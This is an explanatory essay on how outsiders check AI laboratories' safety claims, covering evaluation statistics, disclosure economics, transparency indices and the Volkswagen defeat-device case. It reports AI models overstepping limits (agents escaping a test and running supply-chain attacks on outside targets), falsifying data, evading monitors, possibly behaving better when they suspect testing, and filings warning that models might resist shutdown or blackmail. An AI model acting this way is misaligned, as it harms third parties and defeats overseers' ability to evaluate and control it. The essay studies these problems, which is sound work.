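# Independent checks on AI laboratories' safety claims: reproducible evaluation, whistleblowers and investigative journalism

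## Safety claims and the people who check them

AI laboratories, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, are companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They test their models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and publish the results themselves. Several groups check what they publish: evaluators repeat the tests or run their own, employees disclose what they have seen inside the company, and journalists obtain documents and compare accounts. The subject became more urgent in July 2026, when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, disclosed a break-in by autonomous AI agents. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its security tests, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) recounts.

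### One claim and what stands behind it

A system card is the document a laboratory publishes with a new model to report its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, describes a test prompted by the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking exercises in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", and planted a second flag as a decoy in the software around the exercise, where the model was not supposed to look. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, mounted a substantial attack on the decoy 55.4% of the time. Astra never attacked it, and captured the proper flag legitimately 1.3% of the time.

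That looks like a large improvement. How much of it should a reader believe? It depends on some things that the percentages leave open.

- How many runs lie behind the zero. As a rule of thumb, if nothing happens in *n* runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. No attacks in 100 runs would leave room for a rate of 3%, and no attacks in 1,000 runs for 0.3%.
- Whether training had prepared Astra for this test. OpenAI states that it built no training exercises to target the decoy, though its training does penalise cheating in general.
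- Whether Astra took the situation for real. OpenAI had another model read Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts) and found a good deal of speculation about the test itself, mostly about whether the task was impossible by design.
- Whether restraint here carries over to other settings. OpenAI revised the card on 9 September to stress that an absence of failures in such tests does not establish reliability elsewhere.

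On the last point, outside evidence suggests the opposite. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, put Astra into simulated security exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. OpenAI published the results in its own card. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after targets outside the exercise, for example with supply-chain attacks, which hide malicious code in software that other people will install. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet use more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500.

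AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) followed on 28 September, with the finding that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. Help Net Security gives the rates of completed attacks as 29.2% of runs for Astra, 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. (The 29.2% does not match 60 of 499, which is 12%, and a reader would need the instructions and the counting rule behind each figure before comparing them.)

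OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better than Sol at "staying within its authorized scope", but Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's test. Neither result refutes the other. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block attacks, and it said the test's main limitation was that Astra may have acted differently because it suspected a simulation. A model could also leave a planted decoy alone and still misjudge an open internet connection. But the comparison casts doubt on the general wording of OpenAI's claim, and the decoy test alone could not have revealed this problem.

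### Who does the checking

OpenAI's decoy test was a first-party evaluation, and its published result is a self-report because the laboratory produced, selected and published the evidence. AISI's test was a third-party evaluation, meaning one run by an organisation that did not build the model.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the laboratories founded, lists three uses for outside assessors. They can confirm a laboratory's work by rerunning its tests or going over its reasoning. They can probe the same claim with their own methods, as AISI did. Or they can lend expertise and labour that the laboratory lacks, which the Forum concedes is more about designing tests for the developer than evaluating safety claims. When a laboratory mentions "external testing", it could mean any of the three.

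The main checkers are these:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how much work models can do on their own, with a focus on AI research itself; Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present its latest tests of public models.
- AISI tests cyber, chemical and biological capabilities as well as safeguards, often before release, and has published pre-deployment results since November 2024.
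- Apollo Research looks for strategic deception and sabotage by models.
- Epoch AI, a research institute, runs benchmarks and keeps public data on models and the computing power behind them.
- Whistleblower support groups help employees who want to report a danger to find lawyers and to decide whom to tell.
- The press finds sources and documents inside the companies and sets them against the official account.

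### Four kinds of claim

Here, a safety claim is a checkable statement that a laboratory makes about its models or itself. There are four kinds of safety claim, and evidence that settles one kind may be useless for another.

A capability claim is about what a model can do. Laboratories make these claims largely because of their safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. These published policies set out which risks a laboratory tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. In the usual procedure, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, an internal team tests whether a model has crossed a threshold, and if it has, the company adds protections and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Findings that a model falls short of a threshold are therefore important. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5,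 for instance, Anthropic credits the model with capabilities relevant to making known chemical or biological weapons but not novel ones.

A single success proves that a model can do a task, but the strength of a claim that it cannot depends on elicitation, the effort testers made to bring out the most the model can do. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's simulated company network, "Zero Energy", in every completed run, but the median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A tester with a one-day limit would have recorded at least half of those runs as failures. Successes also need careful description. Zero Energy had no human defenders, and a router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

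A behaviour claim is about what a model tends to do when it has the choice. Supporting one requires many runs, in situations close to real use, and some reason to think that the model does not behave better when observed. OpenAI tested Astra on a large and fairly realistic sample, replaying 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, and counted 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. Apollo Research, which had three days for its tests, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, 50.6% of Astra's samples included a stated suspicion that it was being tested, and Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were no substantial evidence in either direction.

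Claims about safeguards concern the protections around a model: refusals, filters, monitoring, and limits on who gets access. They are separate from capability claims because the same model can ship with different protections. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, covered in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), are one model with two levels of safeguards. Testing a safeguards claim requires a determined attack on the exact configuration that users will get, and the result depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. The security firm Gray Swan, allowing 15 attempts per scenario, estimated an 8.5% success rate for hidden malicious instructions against Astra with safeguards on, down from 27.0% for Sol.

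Outsiders often don't get to test the exact configuration that a lab's safety claim describes. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 earlier in 2026, it reported that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals) in the cyber domain. OpenAI's evidence came from red-teaming campaigns (organised attempts to break the safeguards) that it had arranged itself. AISI could not properly test the final version, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word for the claim.

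The remaining kind of claim is about the company's own conduct. OpenAI states that it encrypts saved copies of Astra, monitors all of the model's tool use inside the company, and paused internal work that did not meet its new rules until it complied. Testing the model would not show whether this is true. The evidence is in logs, internal messages and staff members' memories, so an outsider needs either an invitation or a source inside the company. METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic and interviewed employees by invitation in 2026, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. Without an invitation, whistleblowers and reporters are more or less the only way to check such claims.

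### The argument for outside checks

1. The laboratory knows more about its models and its conduct than the public does.
2. The laboratory gains from being believed.
3. Its report is therefore weaker evidence than the same report from a disinterested party.
4. An outside check adds evidence only if it would probably have come out differently had the claim been false.

Few people dispute the first premise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) acknowledges that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive and some would help malicious actors. The second premise needs little defense for companies that sell the models they test, although their incentives are more mixed than they look.

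The step to the third premise does not assume that anyone lies. A laboratory chooses which tests to run, when a result is good enough to stop testing, and which comparison goes into the summary. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

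The fourth premise cuts against outside evaluators as much as against laboratories, and a little arithmetic makes it precise. By Bayes' rule, a passed check changes the odds that a model is safe as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{safe})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{unsafe})}\times\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which alone determines how far a pass should shift the odds that the model is safe. If a safe model passes a check 95% of the time and an unsafe one passes 90% of the time, the ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Someone who thought the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe should then move only from 50% to 51.4% after a pass. Passing ten independent checks of this quality would bring them to only about 63%, and ten reruns of one flawed design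 are not independent. If an unsafe model passed only 10% of the time, a single pass would take them from 50% to about 90%.

The third premise is an instance of the same rule. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a tester with no stake in the result would pass 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, a ratio of 4.75. If an equally skilled laboratory, free to pick its tests and stop early, would pass the same share of safe models but 60% of unsafe ones, the ratio drops to about 1.6. Both might publish the same sentence, "the model passed".

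Apollo's worry about Astra has the same shape. If an unsafe model recognises half of its tests and behaves well in those, a test that should have passed 20% of unsafe models passes 60% of them, however independent the tester is. (A model that voices a suspicion does not necessarily act on it, so the real loss could be smaller.)

A case from autumn 2026 shows how to apply the rule. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its development, and said that external testing was consistent with this. METR (2026), in a summary that Anthropic included in the card, describes capability tests on five tasks, with access over ten business days. METR cautions that it did not intend to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The findings might have looked somewhat different if the pace had doubled, but five tasks are a very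 indirect gauge of how fast a whole company is working.

Six weeks later METR published its review, based on internal data and staff interviews, and concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems roughly 1.9 times as fast as a year before. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, used that estimate to dispute Anthropic's decision that its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the relevant threshold. The estimate concerned a different internal model, so it does not prove the September claim wrong. But METR's review was a check that could have embarrassed Anthropic, which the five tasks probably were not.

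### The objection from expertise and access

One counterargument is that laboratories are the best testers available and have good reasons to tell the truth. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications and information agency, supports much of the first claim, noting that developers have access to the relevant material and that internal evaluations were more mature than external ones at the time. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* notes that in-house teams can also test during training, when they can still fix what they find. Outside testers also make mistakes. In 2026, AISI had to disclose that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

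A company has reasons to be honest about safety, since it needs accurate results to run its own business and any employee who knows a claim is false could expose it. There is some evidence for this. OpenAI volunteered that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's and that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised the company for reporting plainly that two later models had become less resistant to jailbreaks.

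The objection is that a laboratory's skill and access lower the chance that an unsafe model passes, perhaps by more than self-interest raises it. This is probably right for some claims. A laboratory with full access and a year of practice may well produce better evidence about a model's biological knowledge, for example, than an outsider with three days. A company that publishes bad news is also more credible when it publishes good news, at least about the kinds of problems it has been willing to admit. Its admissions add less credibility on matters of conduct, where the person writing the report may be the person at fault.

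NTIA judged self-assessment unlikely to be sufficient, because those who evaluate themselves may be more forgiving. It also reported an industry warning that requiring companies to publish their internal reviews could make those reviews less thorough, which is a reason to keep them private and add an independent review.

A laboratory can also share its advantage in access. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access close to that of an employee, saying it aimed to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand. The laboratory still decides who gets access, though, and sometimes influences how the evaluators' work is described. METR was not paid for its work on Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

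## Why laboratories disclose some findings and withhold others

The public learns only what a laboratory chooses to publish about its model, unless an outsider tests the model or an insider talks. Economists have studied the general problem since the late 1970s. A seller knows how good its product is, the buyer doesn't, and the seller can either show proof or say nothing. The simplest theory predicts that almost every seller will show proof. AI laboratories clearly don't, and the known reasons the theory fails explain much of what they publish and leave out.

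### Why silence ought to count as bad news

The economist Paul Milgrom argued in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) that buyers will assume any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product. Sanford Grossman published a similar result the same year. Economists call this result "unravelling".

Suppose companies have safety scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each company knows its own score and can prove it at no cost, and customers value a company at the score they expect it to have. If no company published its score, customers would assume the average, 0.5, so any company above 0.5 would do better by publishing. Once those companies publish, customers know that the rest lie between 0 and 0.5, and they assume 0.25. Then every company above 0.25 wants to publish, then every company above 0.125, and so on, until only the company with the lowest score has nothing to gain by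 publishing.

If this explanation were complete, disclosure laws would be unnecessary, because companies would voluntarily disclose even mediocre results to keep customers from assuming something worse.

Results from tests that a laboratory picks itself are weaker than proof. But even with perfect proof, the argument fails if publishing has a downside for the laboratory or if customers aren't sure that it has a result to publish.

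### When publishing has a price

Robert Verrecchia's model of 1983 adds a cost of disclosure, *c*. A company with score *q* now ends up with *q* − *c* if it publishes. Say that all companies below some threshold *t* keep quiet. Customers then value a silent company at the average of that group, which is *t*/2. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

$$t-c=\frac{t}{2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad t=2c$$

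If publishing costs 0.2, the threshold is 0.4, so the bottom 40% of companies stay silent. Customers assume a value of 0.2 for any company that says nothing. A company at 0.5 publishes because it nets 0.3, while a company at 0.3 stays silent because it would net only 0.1. Once the cost reaches 0.5, no company publishes.

When disclosure is costly, a company's silence is weaker evidence of bad findings, because some fairly good companies also stay silent. They accept a lower reputation than they deserve because correcting it would cost too much.

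### When nobody knows whether the company has looked

Ronald Dye's 1985 model again assumes that disclosure is free, but also that only some companies have evidence and that those without it can't prove they have none. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a later paper that builds on this idea, gives the example of a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces a result that shows high quality but says nothing about one that shows low quality, and buyers can't tell his silence from that of a seller whose test was inconclusive.

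Let *p* be the share of companies that hold a result. Two groups are silent: the companies without a result, a share 1 − *p* with an average score of 1/2, and the companies with a result below the threshold, a share *pt* with an average of *t*/2. Customers value silence at the average of the two groups together, and at the threshold this equals the company's own score:

$$t=\frac{(1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{2}+pt\cdot\frac{t}{2}}{(1-p)+pt}$$

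Multiplying out gives *pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0, and the positive solution is

$$t=\frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{1+\sqrt{1-p}}$$

| Share of companies holding a result | Score below which they hide it | Share of silent companies that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

The last column is the useful one for readers of system cards. A company that reports no result for a test is probably withholding a bad result if 90% of companies have run the test, but if only half have, most of the companies that report nothing have no bad result to withhold.

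A law that required every laboratory to run a given test would make silence about the results more revealing, even if it didn't require publication. This would work only if the public knew that the test had taken place and roughly what it covered. Without such a law, a laboratory can choose not to test. It then has no result to withhold, but the public can't tell whether its silence hides a bad one.

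In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that scores AI companies, complained of "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, with no data on its models' ability to do AI research. An outsider can't tell whether xAI never ran such tests or ran them and disliked the results.

Required testing has a limit because the two problems can occur together. With a disclosure cost of 0.2 and half of the companies informed, the same algebra (with *t* − *c* on the left-hand side) gives a threshold of 0.63. Making every company test would lower the threshold only to 0.40. Lowering it further would require reducing the disclosure cost or making silence worse for the company.

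### What publishing costs a laboratory

Rivals also read system cards, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index gives some idea of how much companies mind this. Its December 2025 edition comes from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). For each indicator, scorers award one point if they find a specific fact about a model and zero if they don't. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a total of one point on the first 29 indicators, which cover the data and computing power behind its models o3 and o4-mini.

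OpenAI earned that point by naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. Competitors learn almost nothing from this. OpenAI did not disclose the size of its training data or the amount of computation in the final training run, although a figure to one significant digit would have earned the point for each. The scorers gave no credit for vague statements, such as OpenAI's claim that its data processing includes "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality", in which they found no substantive information.

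Some of the other omissions may protect the same secrets. For example, OpenAI gave no figure for energy use. CRFM's sample answer for that indicator calculates energy use from training computation with a conversion factor, so a rival could use an energy figure to work out the training computation. But trade secrecy does not explain well why OpenAI withheld what its data workers earn and where they live. Outsiders cannot tell from the omission alone whether a company is withholding a fact because it is embarrassing or because it is commercially valuable.

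Facts about training data bear on safety findings because someone who doesn't know what a model trained on can't easily tell whether it had already seen the questions in a safety test. Anthropic, like OpenAI, leaves some of these facts out. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the scorers noted that Anthropic mentions training on data from users who opt in but leaves unclear which products that covers.

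A bad finding can also delay a release. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Anthropic has told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that don't adopt similar ones. If a test result delays a release by three months, the company loses a large part of the period in which a new model earns the most. This gives it a reason to publish fewer alarming results, and probably to look less hard for them.

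Security is the most defensible reason to withhold a finding, and often a good one, because a full account of how testers got a model to help with a weapon would help others do the same. The public can't check whether a redaction protects people or the company, but a reviewer who sees the unredacted text can. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate sections on redactions and on external review, so the company at least treats the two as related.

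Fear of lawsuits may also discourage disclosure. The Future of Life Institute reports that wrongful-death suits against major AI companies have multiplied, many of them over chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide. Anthropic has conceded that it may not be able to insure itself adequately against claims for harm, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. An internal report that a model encourages self-harm could become evidence in court, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company not to publish it, or not to write it at all.

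### Legal duties, politics and reputation

The law also pushes laboratories towards disclosure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of rules that refer to laboratories' safety frameworks. In the European Union, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage risks from models used only inside the company. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

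A million-dollar fine is small for a company of Anthropic's size. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.96 billion, or about a million dollars every eight minutes. If California can penalise a company for breaking its own promises, the company is also safer making vague ones. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies already use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development, and they say it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. Much of that wording is older than the California law, so the fine didn't cause it, but the fine gives companies little reason to change it.

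Speaking openly about danger can also bring political trouble. Anthropic told investors that its public positions on AI safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, visa problems for its staff and worse treatment in government procurement, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico.

Reputation can encourage laboratories to disclose findings or to withhold them. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluations, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Anthropic's reputation for safety has helped it recruit. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who has since left the company, joined in 2026 because of that reputation, according to the website The State of AI. He described its safety work as sincere but hard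 to protect while competitors kept advancing. A laboratory with that kind of reputation gains from publishing good safety work but also has more to lose from a scandal.

AI laboratories have less reason to expose each other's failures than companies do in industries where customers blame only the company at fault. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that a serious incident with any company's frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses". A laboratory that publicises a rival's accident may therefore harm itself too.

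### Reasons to exaggerate

Laboratories also have motives to make their models sound more dangerous than they are. A model too dangerous to release is presumably very capable, and customers and investors pay for capability.

In April 2026 Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos because of what hackers could do with it. Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security startup Charlemagne Labs, told Fortune (2026) that he shared the concern about misuse but thought that "there is also a resource limitation at play". Anthropic had implied that Mythos was many times larger and more expensive to run than its Opus models. If Whaling was right, both reasons were real, and the safety reason was more flattering to Anthropic.

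The State of AI argues more broadly that for five years, talk of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) had few drawbacks for Anthropic and set it apart as the safety-conscious laboratory. This is probably partly true, but such talk has become riskier. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, in June 2026, and the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days on national security grounds. A company that described its models as dangerous purely for marketing would have had good reason to stop after that.

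Outsiders can also check a claim of danger more easily than a claim of safety, since one demonstrated break-in is enough to confirm it. But if a laboratory withholds a model, outsiders cannot check whether it is dangerous unless the laboratory lets them test it.

The unravelling model has one audience, which always prefers a higher score. A real laboratory wants customers to think its AI is powerful, regulators to think it is under control, and investors to think both. The same finding can help with one audience and hurt with another, so it's often hard for outsiders to tell whether a laboratory would want to exaggerate it or play it down.

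### Anthropic's prospectus

Since autumn 2026 Anthropic has had to answer to investors, who can sue it. Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a form called the S-1, which describes its business and risks. Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October and, according to The Tech Portal, filed an amended version on 2 November. Its shares began trading on 19 November. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls it the first publicly traded frontier AI company, although Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, were already publicly traded.

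Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought the shares sue over a false statement or omission in this filing if it would matter to a reasonable investor. They don't have to show that the company meant to deceive them. Shareholders can also sue over misleading statements elsewhere, which could include a system card, but they generally have to prove intent or recklessness. In terms of the models above, the law makes withholding information more expensive for the company.

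Anthropic's IPO filing has 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, by CBS News's count. An unpublished draft that circulated in September had roughly 80 out of 261. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, compared the draft with SpaceX's prospectus, which had about 38 out of 277. Anthropic wrote that its models might resist being shut down, conceal information or resort to something like blackmail.

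In the draft, Anthropic told prospective investors that its models' possible awareness of being tested was "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". This admission about the company's own tests is useful to anyone who reads system cards. Apollo Research had the same difficulty with OpenAI's Astra.

The other warnings probably shouldn't change anyone's mind much. Section 11 penalizes a company for leaving out a risk, and a company rarely gets into trouble for listing too many. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. A laboratory with safe models and a laboratory with dangerous ones would both write that a model "could" cause harm, so the warning barely helps to tell them apart.

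Specific figures would help more, but the draft contained fewer of them. Wang and Soni note that Anthropic didn't state how much it spends on safety research. (It had said elsewhere that safety work took up roughly 6% of its research computing during one sample week in July.) A prospectus also covers only what matters to investors. Anthropic warned, for instance, that AI could progress faster than the company's ability to evaluate it, and that this could harm its business. The law doesn't require a company to disclose harms that fall entirely on other people and never cost its shareholders anything.

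Readers disagreed about the tone of the warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic wanted investors to pay for a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that safety might not keep up. Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), saw the immediate question as what misbehaving models would mean for the company's growth. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic was playing down the danger to sound like a normal company, mentioning existential risk only briefly and understating what it would give up for safety. Both reactions are reasonable, because the warnings are extreme for a prospectus but mild for a company whose staff have publicly put the chance that AI kills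 humanity above 10%.

The listing also changes the incentives for everything else Anthropic publishes. Khaleej Times reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his six co-founders held stakes worth a combined total of nearly $150 billion at the offer price. If an alarming finding cut the share price by 10%, they would lose about $15 billion on paper. Outside shareholders can't force them to hide anything, because the founders control 50.1% of the vote. The founders can't sell for up to a year, according to The Tech Portal, so they have some reason to care about problems that would come out within that time.

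OpenAI has also filed for a listing, but confidentially, in June 2026. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI plans to wait until 2027, so the public does not yet have a document from it comparable to Anthropic's.

### Scores for disclosure

Several groups score companies on what they publish. In effect, they act like the sceptical customer in the unravelling argument, because a company that publishes nothing gets no points.

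Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, rated the safety frameworks of twelve companies. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave quotations and reasons for each score so that others can check their judgement. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

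These marks look terrible, but the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. The "peer ceiling" is a better guide to what is feasible. It is the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion, which is 54%. The gap between the ceiling and the median is widest for risk governance (75% compared with 20%), which includes who makes decisions and who audits them. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic got 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, while the median company got zero. Appointing such an executive requires no scientific breakthrough and reveals no trade secret, so the drawbacks of disclosure don't explain the zeros. More likely, most of these companies had no such post to describe.

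The Future of Life Institute's broader summer 2026 index rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. It uses evidence up to 3 June from public material and a questionnaire. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F, and the Institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Information sharing | Existential safety | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
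| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B- | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B- | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | D- | F | No |

The five companies that answered the questionnaire took the top five places, though one of them, Z.ai, scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer. Unravelling would produce this pattern if companies with better practices were more willing to describe them. But answering also gives the experts more to reward, and the Institute counts taking part as one of its 37 indicators, so we can't tell from the ranking which explanation is right.

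Indices of this kind measure disclosure more directly than safety. All nine companies got a better grade for sharing information than for existential safety, which covers their plans and research for preventing AI catastrophes. Anthropic got its best grade for sharing information and its worst for existential safety. The Institute's index also uses some evidence beyond documents, such as benchmark results for how models behave, while the frameworks rating covers only what companies have written down. Stelling and colleagues say that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice.

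The two indices also don't count as fully separate evidence, because the Institute's four indicators for safety frameworks have the same names as the four dimensions of the SaferAI rating. The Institute keeps the individual experts' grades confidential and lets each expert choose the weights, so outsiders can inspect the evidence but can't recalculate the result.

A good score can also hide changes to a laboratory's promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approaches a danger threshold. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat without a log of changes and the reasons for them.

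Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into safety levels and promised to define level 4 by the time the company reached level 3. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused it of abandoning the promise without saying so. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would trigger level 4. Obsolete updated its article but kept its main point, because the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs, which were missing.

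Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF linked from its page of past versions, but the main summary on that page didn't mention it. An index that scores companies on whether they publish their revisions would presumably give Anthropic credit, even though few customers would have found the PDF.

The Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but judged that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids a person to criticise the company.

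## Outside checks on company claims before frontier AI

A company can publish a great deal about its product and still be wrong or lying about it. Long before AI laboratories existed, outsiders checked companies' claims by measuring products, talking to employees and going through public records. Some of the older cases are useful because most of the facts are now public. The ones below concern diesel cars, blood tests, a criminal risk score and face-analysis software.

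### Volkswagen's "clean diesel"

A manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a new car in the United States, and it submits its own emissions results to get one. The car sits on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published sequence of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. The limit for Volkswagen's diesels was 0.043 grams per kilometre of nitrogen oxides (NOx, gases that contribute to smog). Volkswagen reported that the cars met the standard, the EPA and California's Air Resources Board certified them, and the company marketed them as "clean diesel".

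The EPA also tested some cars after sale, but again on rollers. In 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, asked for tests on the road. It wasn't looking for fraud. Diesels in Europe were emitting far more on the road than the rules allowed, and the ICCT hoped that American models would show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible, as Carder, Besch and colleagues recount in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (2016). It paid West Virginia University about $69,387 for the study. (The engineers had proposed a budget of about $193,662, with several options.)

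Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, describe what the engineers did. They rented two cars, got a third from a private owner, and drove all three around California with a portable analyser on board. This table converts their average NOx readings into multiples of the legal limit:

| Car | Standard test on rollers | Highway | Los Angeles | Hills | San Diego | San Francisco |
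|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.5 | 14 | 23 | 35 | 34 | not driven |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.4 | 8 | 19 | 16 | 16 | 19 |
| BMW | not tested | 1.1 | 1.6 | 9.5 | not driven | 1.2 |

The engineers put the Jetta at 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat at 5 to 20 times. The BMW was about ten times over the limit on the hills and close to it elsewhere. The engineers left the makes out of their report and named them later.

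Thompson and colleagues had taken care to rule out ordinary explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code. On the rollers, the portable analyser's total for NOx came within about 10% of the laboratory instruments' total. The road tests began with warm engines, which should have made the results cleaner than those of the standard test, which starts cold. Even so, they didn't accuse anyone of cheating. They wondered whether the Passat's catalyst was too small or the car was limiting its use of the fluid that cleans its exhaust, and they warned against generalising from three cars.

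The real cause was software that recognised the speeds of the standard test and turned the emissions controls fully on, then cut them back on the road. In a statement of facts agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that its engineers had been designing this "defeat device" since 2006. A later version also checked whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, because cars tested on rollers are not steered.

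When the study came out, Volkswagen managers decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. For more than 18 months, employees gave regulators innocent technical explanations and offered fixes that didn't address the cause. They presented one software update as an improvement to the cars, but it also made them better at detecting a test.

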